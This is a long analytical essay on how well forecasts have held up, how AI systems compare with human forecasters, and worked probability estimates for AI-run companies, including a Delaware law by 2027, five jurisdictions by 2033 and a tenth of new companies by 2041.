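Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true, but the decade depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easier to score. The actual figure was about 370.

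Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check the forecast found one source that counted people aged 15 and over, and another whose figures were substantially different. A question about AI-run companies that relies on a particular state register could also become hard to resolve if the state changes what it publishes.

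Most of the old forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. There is usually no simple benchmark to compare forecasts against, so an easy prediction looks as impressive as a hard one. Muehlhauser adds that organisers rarely planned to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

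In 2017, Dmitry Kaminskiy estimated that software would take over most duties in typical corporations by 2027. His estimate is vague and has no probability or benchmark.

Muehlhauser also looked into a popular claim, based on Tetlock's earlier research, that the accuracy of expert forecasts declines towards chance five years ahead. He found that accuracy did decline towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

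### The sceptical and moderate readings

Sceptics think forecasting world events many years ahead is futile, because small accidents can change the course of history and nobody can measure all of them in advance. They would say the nuclear specialists were lucky, or had easy questions in a quiet period. They can point out that specialist knowledge gave no advantage on questions about borders, which made up more than half of the total.

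Moderates, who expect some subjects to be predictable and others not, reply that the nuclear specialists beat generalists even when only the hard cases are counted. They say this is true whether the hard cases are just the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons or also include Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

The moderates are more persuasive than the sceptics about ten-year forecasts in general, because both groups of forecasters beat a benchmark that used hindsight. But this is little help in judging forecasts about AI-run companies. The sceptics' doubts are stronger there, because the subject has no base rate and depends on a fast-changing technology.

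### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025.

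Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities that they assigned to what happened, taken from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
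| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated the progress of climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and specialists 600,000.

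The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, and the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The specialists may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because they expected rapid change in everything.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which such programs predict well. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians did not clearly beat the program that extended the trend. A forecaster should therefore have a good reason to depart from the trend when forecasting two or three years ahead.

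The institute's later panel on AI made a similar error. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

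That conclusion is probably right, but this example is weaker evidence for it than it looks. According to a comment below the post, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The problems also change over time, and the question counts the best score any model reaches, so one lucky result can settle it.

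The AI Futures Project made the opposite error in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In early 2026 its members graded the scenario's claims about 2025 and found that the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the other claims were on track. The group was grading its own work, and the result depends on which measures it chose. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen in May 2028. But AI progress sped up after the grading, and by November 2026 the group had moved its forecasts earlier again.

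Dario Amodei has made a forecast closer to the subject of AI-run companies. At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, he predicted with 70–80% confidence that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026. Taken as 75%, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong. Sam Altman's remark that ten-person, billion-dollar companies will appear "pretty soon" cannot be scored because it sets no deadline.

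A judge would still have to settle some details of Amodei's forecast, such as whether "billion-dollar" refers to the company's value or its sales, and whether contractors count as employees. Even if the forecast clearly came true, it would not show that AI can run a company, because the one employee might make every important decision and use AI only to carry them out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will first report valuations of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Both gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. The question will be a useful test of adoption, but resolving it will take years.

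### Whether errors on capability and adoption cancel out

Forecasters may underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much people will use it. The tournament loosely fits this pattern, since its forecasters underestimated AI test scores and overestimated how fast companies would build carbon-capture machines. Kaminskiy's estimate for 2027 also looks far too optimistic about adoption.

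A plausible reason for this pattern is that one laboratory can raise the best test score overnight with one good model, while adoption depends on thousands of owners and often on their banks, insurers and lawyers. A forecaster who expects both to move at a moderate pace will underestimate how fast test scores rise and overestimate how fast adoption grows.

The evidence for this is weak, though. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about capability at first, and carbon capture is very different from AI. Kaminskiy was also promoting his own firm's software. A proper test would be to ask the same people to forecast both the capability and adoption of the same technology, then score their forecasts.

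If the errors run in opposite directions, they can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to run a shop in 2030 and a thousand owners to let it do so two years later. If AI can do it in 2028 but owners take four years, the forecast of 2032 is right, although both of its parts are wrong by two years. The forecaster would then be badly wrong about any country where a new law shortened the delay. A forecaster who records the capability date and the delay separately can correct each one as evidence comes in.

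### Judging a forecast before its date

People who have to act on a forecast for 2041 before then can look at how well the forecaster has done on nearer questions. The nuclear specialists were more accurate than generalists over ten years and still more accurate over 25. But in the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about risks by 2100, so their record is little help in deciding whom to believe about those risks.

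Short-term indicators help only when rival forecasts imply different values for them. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance that AI-run companies will be common in 2041 and another gives 10%, but both expect Delaware to have fewer than five AICs by December 2028. Counting AICs would then do little to show who is right. A more useful indicator would be one they already disagree about, such as how often owners of AI-managed shops will have to step in.

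Conditional questions can show that forecasters who give the same probability disagree about the reasons for it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. If the regime is still in power after five years, the first forecaster should change their estimate much more than the second. Similarly, two people who give the same probability for AI-run companies in 2035 could give separate probabilities for capable AI, and for legal permission if capable AI exists.

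A conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect. Someone might give a high chance that five other states will copy the AIC if Delaware passes its bill, either because Delaware's example would persuade them or because Delaware will pass the bill only if legislators everywhere are becoming keen on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that nobody can write the rules of a conditional bet so that it captures only the causal claim. Nobody can score the forecast if Delaware never passes the bill.

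When no public record can settle a question, researchers sometimes ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" description was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

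Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. In Bouchard's example, researchers ask what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer about 100%, because the volcanologists will nearly all agree on what happened. Someone else with the same belief might answer 51%, the average of the two possible results weighted by their probabilities. Readers cannot tell from the answers alone which method people used. The institute changed the wording of its report after the criticism.

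The panel's AGI forecast, which has a median year of 2050, avoids this problem because the panellists gave the probability that most of them would agree that AGI exists. But any method that rewards people for predicting their colleagues' judgments will give a member who repeats a mistake shared by the whole panel a better score than one who corrects it.

Tetlock and colleagues also want rival schools to bet their reputations on a study before it begins. In their example, the sceptics expect specialists to have no advantage in forecasts more than five years ahead, and the moderates expect a modest one. As an effect size (the gap between two groups in standard deviations), the sceptics expect 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the moderates expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both expectations follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 is about 800 times as likely on the moderate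 view as on the sceptical one, while an effect of exactly 0 is less than four times as likely on the sceptical view. One study could therefore decide the argument against the sceptics, but it would take several to decide it in their favour.

The actual effect on the nuclear questions was 0.40. The sceptics lost nothing, because Tetlock and colleagues made up the bet after seeing the result. The bet would have been meaningful only if real sceptics had agreed to it beforehand.

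Forecasters who disagree about AI could settle part of their argument about capability by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, but on even the slowest recent trend it would do so in 2027. The two sides could agree now on how far each would move its later forecasts if it turned out to be wrong. The result would be weak evidence about whether owners will trust AI with their companies.

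### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts quickly and cheaply. Their developers usually start from an ordinary model and add a program that makes it search for evidence, split the problem into parts and combine several estimates. The main public comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half from regularly updated data such as share prices.

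In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute also warned that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024 and that comparisons with them become less reliable over time.

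In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment replied that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome.

A more serious problem is that the AI systems could see market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices that the forecasters had been given. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters', was demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Much of the apparent skill on these questions may therefore come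 from the people who set the prices. Most questions about AI-run companies in 2041 will have no market price for the systems to use.

In other contests, AI has been getting closer to the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters scored higher than AI systems on Metaculus in four consecutive quarters up to mid-2025, although one of those leads was within the margin of error. By spring 2026, an AI system had come third in a Metaculus contest with about fifty questions.

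None of this tests forecasts ten years ahead, because the AI systems are too new to have a record that long. Researchers could give them old questions, such as those from 1997, but a model trained on the internet has later events in its training data, such as North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims based on old questions because information about the answers often leaks into the test.

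Only a few examples exist for long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. One read more than 200 sources in five minutes, charged $8 and gave 7%. The other gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The blog's author also asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave it 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and admitted that he didn't accept the answer. He suspected that the question was too different from those the systems had forecast well, and the same doubt applies to questions about a new kind of company.

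Further progress in AI forecasting could provide some evidence on the dispute between sceptics and moderates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI systems may level off near the best human forecasters, which would suggest people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If the systems keep improving beyond that level, the limit is further away. But the first evidence will come from short-term questions.

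### Why agreement is not accuracy

Nobody knows whether the three answers about colds in 2040 are right, even though they are similar. The two AI systems may have been trained on many of the same web pages, which could lead them to the same mistakes. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which specialists and superforecasters in the tournament had agreed was unlikely to happen that early.

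Averaging several forecasts removes only the errors that they do not share. If each of n forecasts has a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two errors is c, the typical error of their average is

s × √(c + (1 − c) ÷ n)

If ten forecasts are each off by about 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 6 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average is off by about 18 points, which is hardly better than a single forecast. Adding a thousand more forecasts with the same correlation would not bring the error below about 17.9 points.

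People can also agree because they were asked the question in the same way. Bouchard cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other rare events, such as a lightning strike. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, a far larger gap than most disagreements between experts.

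Readers should check what forecasts about AI-run companies are based on before treating them as independent support for one another. If five forecasters all extrapolate METR's time horizon, a flaw in that measure will make all five wrong in the same direction.

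## Worked forecasts for one, three-to-seven and seven-to-fifteen years

A worked forecast lists every estimate behind the final probability and then varies each one. The examples for the three horizons cover a Delaware law, other jurisdictions and new companies in general. Every probability in these examples is illustrative unless it comes from a named source.

### December 2027: a law in Delaware

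> On 31 December 2027, will Delaware have a law, not overridden by federal law, that allows an AI agent to be the legal manager of a company?

The law counts even if nobody has yet formed a company under it. As Quinn reported on 19 November 2026, no legislator had introduced the draft, so four things still have to happen:

P(yes) = P(introduced) × P(passed | introduced) × P(signed | passed) × P(no federal override | signed)

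The practical deadline is the end of June, well before December. Under the state constitution, reproduced in FindLaw's *Constitution of the State of Delaware, Art. II, § 4*, the legislature convenes on the second Tuesday of January, which is 12 January in 2027. It cannot sit past the last day of June unless the governor or the presiding officers recall it. The Delaware General Assembly's *2027 Legislative Calendar* lists sessions until the end of June. If no bill has passed by then, the answer will almost certainly be "no".

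The legislature has less time than the dates suggest. Legislators meet on only about 50 days a year, from Tuesday to Thursday, and break for about six weeks in February and early March for budget hearings (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). A committee must hear a bill within 12 session days of receiving it. January usually has nine session days after the opening, so a committee that took all the time allowed would not hear the bill until March. Its chair can then kill the bill by doing nothing. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first has to vote again, and amendments are likely because the draft seems to exclude ordinary consumers by mistake.

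The draft has an 85% chance of being introduced. WHYY reported in September that lawmakers were expected to take it up in January, but the project has already missed one session. According to EIN Presswire's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, the state's AI Commission was to draft the legislation by January 2026. The draft is dated 2 June, four weeks before that year's session ended.

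The estimated chance of passage is 45%. About 10% of state AI bills seem to pass, and we assume that 90% of Delaware's company-law bills do. The estimate is an average of these two rates, with slightly more weight on the AI bills.

The bill needs three-fifths of each chamber. Before the November election the Democrats had 27 representatives and 15 senators, two more than each chamber requires. With similar numbers in 2027, the bill would need Republican votes if three Democrats in either chamber opposed it. Two Republican leaders praised the sandbox in 2025. The Democratic senator Stephanie Hansen also said that year that it would put Delaware ahead of other states, but she had doubts by September 2026, so praise in 2025 is weak evidence of how legislators will vote in 2027.

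Governor Meyer's signature is **97% likely**, because he supports the plan. Even if he changed his mind, three-fifths of each chamber could override a veto, and the bill already needs that many votes to pass. Delay is also unlikely to matter. He signed the 2025 resolution on 23 July, four weeks after its first recorded action, according to BillSponsor.

**The probability of no federal override is 98%.** The new Congress meets on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where 60 votes are normally needed to end a debate. Both counts are far short of the two-thirds needed to override President Trump's veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain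 under divided government.

Some of the federal proposals would affect the AIC without blocking it. Two bills that Crowell & Moring lists would make operators of AI agents liable for hacking, which could reduce the owner's protection. A more drastic plan would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), this plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company". It is therefore unclear whether a shop with an AI manager would need a charter.

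The four estimates multiply to 36%. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Step | Central value (illustrative) | Range tried (illustrative) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 85% | 70–95% | 30–41% |
| Passed by 30 June | 45% | 20–70% | 16–57% |
| Signed | 97% | 90–99% | 34–37% |
| No federal override | 98% | 90–99.5% | 33–37% |

The forecast is 11% with all four estimates at the bottom of their ranges and 66% with all four at the top. Most of that spread comes from passage, so a forecaster with limited time should spend it counting votes in the state legislature in Dover. Congressional pressure matters mainly if it frightens state legislators, in which case it belongs in the estimate for passage.

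Each Delaware General Assembly lasts two years, so a bill that stalls in June 2027 can continue in January 2028. A "no" in December 2027 would therefore not mean that Delaware had rejected the idea.

### From one year to many

For longer periods, forecasters often start from an annual hazard, like the rate at which states copied the LLC. If the hazard is f, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − f. The chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − f)^T, so the cumulative risk is

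1 − (1 − f)^T

| Annual hazard | Over 1 year | Over 7 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 13% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% | 79% |

An event that looks negligible each year can be more likely than not by 2041. Small disagreements about the annual risk also grow over time. If one forecaster puts it at 2% and another at 5%, their estimates of the cumulative risk are 28 points apart by the fifteenth year.

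The formula assumes that every year is alike, which is a poor assumption when AI is improving. While AI cannot run a shop, few legislators have a reason to pass a law for AI managers. Once it can, the hazard could rise several times over. The general version gives each year its own hazard:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_T)

Suppose the annual hazard is 1% for three years and 10% afterwards. The chance that the event happens within seven years is then 36%. A forecaster who fits a constant hazard to that figure gets about 6.2% a year, which overestimates the chance within three years (18% instead of 3%) and underestimates the chance within fifteen (62% instead of 73%).

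Uncertainty about the annual hazard lowers the fifteen-year forecast. If 2% and 10% are equally likely, the fifteen-year risk is the average of 26% and 79%, or 53%, whereas putting the average hazard of 6% into the formula gives 60%. Seven years without the event would make the lower value more likely and reduce the estimated hazard from 6% to 4.8%. A forecast for AI-run companies should therefore fall with each year that passes without the event and rise as AI improves.

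### December 2033: five jurisdictions

"Will at least five jurisdictions allow companies with no human manager?" could already be true. Quinn notes that several states recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, and Nay claims that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running an ordinary LLC. If silence in the law counts as permission, there may be nothing left to forecast. A stricter version is more useful:

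> On 31 December 2033, will at least five jurisdictions (countries or US states) have laws in force that expressly allow an AI agent to be a company's only manager, with no person required to approve its decisions?

DAO laws that mention only smart contracts would not count. The current number is zero.

A simple model has two parts, the date when AI can run a small company reliably and the speed at which laws then spread. It assumes that the spread starts one year after AI reaches that level, and it counts only the 50 US states. If each state has an annual hazard h, the chance that it has adopted a law after T years is a = 1 − (1 − h)^T. If the states decide independently,

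P(at least five) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) aᵏ (1 − a)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k states from 50. For slow diffusion, the model borrows the 2.1% a year at which DAO laws spread. For fast diffusion it uses the 9% of LLC laws between 1988 and 1992.

| AI can run a small company by the end of | Years for laws to spread | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
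| 2027 | 5 | 58% | Over 99% |
| 2029 | 3 | 19% | Over 99% |
| 2031 | 1 | Under 1% | 47% |
| Not by 2033 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The weights for the rows come from the probability tree for scenarios, in which AI has a 30% chance of reaching this level by the end of 2029, a 45% chance of reaching it between 2030 and 2033, and a 25% chance of not reaching it by the end of 2033. If the 30% is split into 10% for the first row and 20% for the second, the probability is 10% with slow diffusion and 51% with fast diffusion. Slow diffusion should get more weight because nothing comparable to the 1988 tax ruling on LLCs has happened for AI managers. Weighting slow diffusion at 70% and fast diffusion at 30% gives a forecast of 22%.

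More optimistic capability dates, weighted 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% from the earliest row to the last, raise the forecast from 22% to 38%. Replacing certain slow diffusion with certain fast diffusion raises it from 10% to 51%. At this horizon, knowing about legislatures therefore helps a forecaster more than knowing about AI.

Early success could also make legislators move faster, so the two parts may not be independent. If fast diffusion has a 60% chance when AI is capable by 2029 and a 15% chance otherwise, the forecast rises only three points, to 25%.

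The zeros in the last row are too low. Legislators may act before the technology works, as Delaware's draft shows, and the law firm Fasken warns that a state might create such companies for the revenue without a real legal or technological reason. The forecast is also too low because it leaves out other countries, and Fasken thinks a jurisdiction outside North America could act.

Temporary laws are a reason for a lower probability, because the forecast is for laws in force on one day. Delaware's scheme, for example, would expire three years after enactment. If exactly five states passed such laws and each independently had a 20% chance of letting its law lapse before the end of 2033, the chance that all five would still be in force then would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

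Supporters of the AIC can point to other company forms that met early resistance and then spread widely. The announcement in Fortune (2026) names the series LLC, which keeps separate pools of assets and debts inside one company, and the public benefit corporation, which commits to a public purpose as well as profit. These examples show that a new form can spread quickly, but they are weak evidence of how likely that is, because people tend to forget the forms that failed to spread.

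### December 2041: a tenth of new companies

> In at least one of the world's five largest economies, will at least 10% of the companies registered in 2041 have no person who makes or approves their day-to-day management decisions?

No register records who really makes a company's decisions, so researchers would have to survey a random sample of new companies. Americans file more than five million applications for new businesses a year, so the threshold of a tenth is high and could mean several hundred thousand companies. But software can form companies in bulk, and one owner whose agent registered 100,000 empty shells could decide the forecast's outcome without changing how anybody does business. The survey should therefore include only companies with a bank account and some sales.

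Extending the 2033 model by eight years would assume that its structure stays correct, and that is the main thing in doubt. An alternative is to write down several models that disagree about the structure, and average them:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

Each w is the probability that a model is the right one, and together they add up to 1.

**Rapid replacement** gives a 70% chance. It assumes dates close to the AI Futures Project's, on which AI could automate white-collar work around 2028. On this view, companies with human managers then lose to cheaper rivals, and legislators adapt the law because owners and tax revenue would otherwise go elsewhere. Its weakest assumptions are that nobody deliberately slows AI down and that owners will trust software with their money once it can do the job.

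The **gradual adoption** model gives a 25% chance that the AI-run share of new companies will reach 10% by 2041. It treats AI management like other business practices, which spread along an S-shaped curve. If the share is 0.1% in 2031, the odds (the AI-run share divided by the rest) have to grow 111-fold in ten years. That is 6.8 doublings, or one every 18 months.

**Human on paper** gives 3%. In this model, AI may be capable enough to run a company, but banks, insurers, courts or company law still require a person to answer for the company. China's legal representatives and the EU's rules on AI that manages staff already work roughly like this. Owners therefore name someone to approve what the software proposes.

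| Weight on rapid replacement | Weight on gradual adoption | Weight on human on paper | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 16% |

The same three models produce forecasts from 16% to 50%, depending on how they are weighted. Raising the gradual model's estimate from 25% to 35% would move the equally weighted forecast by only about three percentage points. Choosing the weights therefore deserves more effort than refining one model.

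If exactly one model is right and the weights are the probabilities of each, the rules of probability require the ordinary weighted average, which is 33% here. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 22%. That can be sensible for pooling the opinions of people who are all estimating the same thing.

The question's wording can affect the forecast as much as the weights do. Under the rule above, a person who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as a human manager. If the question didn't count such people, and the human-on-paper model then gave 40%, the equally weighted forecast would rise to at least 45% without any change in the companies themselves.

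No forecaster has a fifteen-year track record on AI-run companies that could fix the weights, but events along the way can shift them. For example, rapid replacement might give an 80% chance that at least 1,000 AI-run companies will have audited accounts by December 2029, while gradual adoption gives 30% and human on paper 5%. Starting from equal weights, a forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the claim proves true, rapid replacement's weight rises to 70% and the forecast for 2041 to 55%. If it proves false, the weight falls to 11% and the forecast to 19%.

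### The Metaculus question on AI chief executives

The Metaculus question *When will the first company with a market cap above the given* (will_aldred, 2024) provides a rough check. It is about the first company openly run by an AI chief executive. In November 2025, the median forecast was August 2050 for a company worth $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth $1 trillion. Only 18 people had made a forecast.

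The median date of August 2050 is almost nine years after the end of the longest horizon here, so these forecasters gave less than a 50% chance by December 2041. The median alone does not show how much less. If the hazard were constant from November 2025, it would be about 2.8% a year, which gives a chance of about 36% by the end of 2041. If the hazard rises over time, as it probably does, the chance by the end of 2041 is lower for the same median.

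That is close to the equally weighted 33%, but the match means very little because the two questions can have different answers. Hundreds of thousands of tiny AI-run shops could exist without any being worth $1 billion. Or one billionaire could appoint an AI chief executive in 2030 while almost all new companies kept human managers. A large company might also prefer to keep a human in the title and let software do the work, which would not meet the "openly" condition.

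Having only 18 forecasters adds to the uncertainty. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% interval for the median would run from about the fifth-earliest answer to the fifth-latest. The November 2025 figure also predates Andon Market, Delaware's draft and METR's report on the faster pace at Anthropic. It is reasonable evidence that a few interested people expected a long wait at the time, but it shouldn't change a December 2026 forecast much.

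### The missing two years

The one-year horizon ends in December 2027, and the next one begins in December 2029. The gap covers 2028 and 2029, when several capability forecasts place the largest changes. If task length doubles every four months, METR's trend reaches year-long tasks at 50% success in September 2028 and at 80% in June 2029. Metaculus forecasts weakly general AI in August 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, ordinary companies would probably also see the consequences in 2028 and 2029.

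A Delaware scheme would produce its first data in the same period. If Meyer signs the bill on 23 July 2027, exactly two years after he signed the earlier resolution, the scheme would have to open by 23 January 2028 under the General Assembly's draft. The committee would have 30 days to decide on an application and could extend that once by another 30, so the first AICs might appear between February and April 2028.

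Anybody could then count the AICs in the register, and optional interim reports could also give the number of applicants, the kinds of business and test results. A test that used its full 24 months would end in early 2030, a few months before the Act expired on 23 July. By December 2029 the public might know how many AICs exist and whether any have failed badly, but not the result of a full 24-month test.

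The simplest fix is to forecast December 2028 and December 2029 as well. The Delaware law had a 36% chance of being enacted by December 2027. If a law not enacted by then has a 25% chance in 2028, while the bill is still alive, the total by December 2028 is 1 − 0.64 × 0.75, or 52%. If a law still not enacted has a 10% chance in 2029, when sponsors would have to start again in a new General Assembly, the total reaches 57%. Giving only the 2027 and 2029 figures would hide that most of the increase comes in 2028.

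### Indicators to watch

An indicator is useful only if the forecaster decides beforehand how far each possible result should move the estimate. The new estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the current one. If a legislator introduces the Delaware bill, the forecast for 2027 rises from 36% to 43%, and if nobody does, it falls to zero. Those results have 85% and 15% chances, so the weighted average is about 36%. The bill's introduction adds only seven points because the forecaster already expected it, and raising the forecast to 60% would count the same evidence twice.

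Some indicators affect the forecasts for each horizon differently. A bill that stalls in June 2027 almost settles the first question but hardly affects the third. In the table, "up" and "down" refer to the chance of a "yes". A dash means little or no change, or that the question has already resolved.

| Date | Indicator | Law in Delaware, 2027 | Five jurisdictions, 2033 | A tenth of new companies, 2041 |
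|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 January 2027 | A Delaware legislator introduces the bill | Slightly up | Slightly up | – |
| End of March 2027 | No committee has heard the bill | Down | Slightly down | – |
| 30 June 2027 | Both chambers have passed the bill | Up, to about 95% | Up | Slightly up |
| 30 June 2027 | The bill is still in committee | Down, almost to zero | Slightly down | – |
| During 2027 | Congress passes a law that overrides state rules on AI managers | Down | Down | Down |
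| December 2027 | METR has measured an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours | – | Slightly up | Up |
| December 2028 | Delaware's register lists at least a dozen AICs | – | Up | Slightly up |
| December 2028 | Delaware's scheme has been open for most of a year with almost no applicants | – | Down | Slightly down |
| December 2028 | A second state or country has passed a law for AI managers | – | Up | Up |
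| December 2029 | Audited accounts show ordinary AI-run shops making a profit with few human rescues | – | Up | Up |
| December 2029 | Banks or insurers routinely refuse companies without a human manager | – | Down | Down |
| Mid-2030 | Delaware extends its law | – | Up | Slightly up |
| Mid-2030 | Delaware lets its law expire | – | Down | Slightly down |
| Any year | An AI-run company ruins many customers, who have nobody to sue | Down, if before the vote | Probably down | Uncertain |
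| December 2033 | Fewer than five jurisdictions have such laws | – | – | Down |
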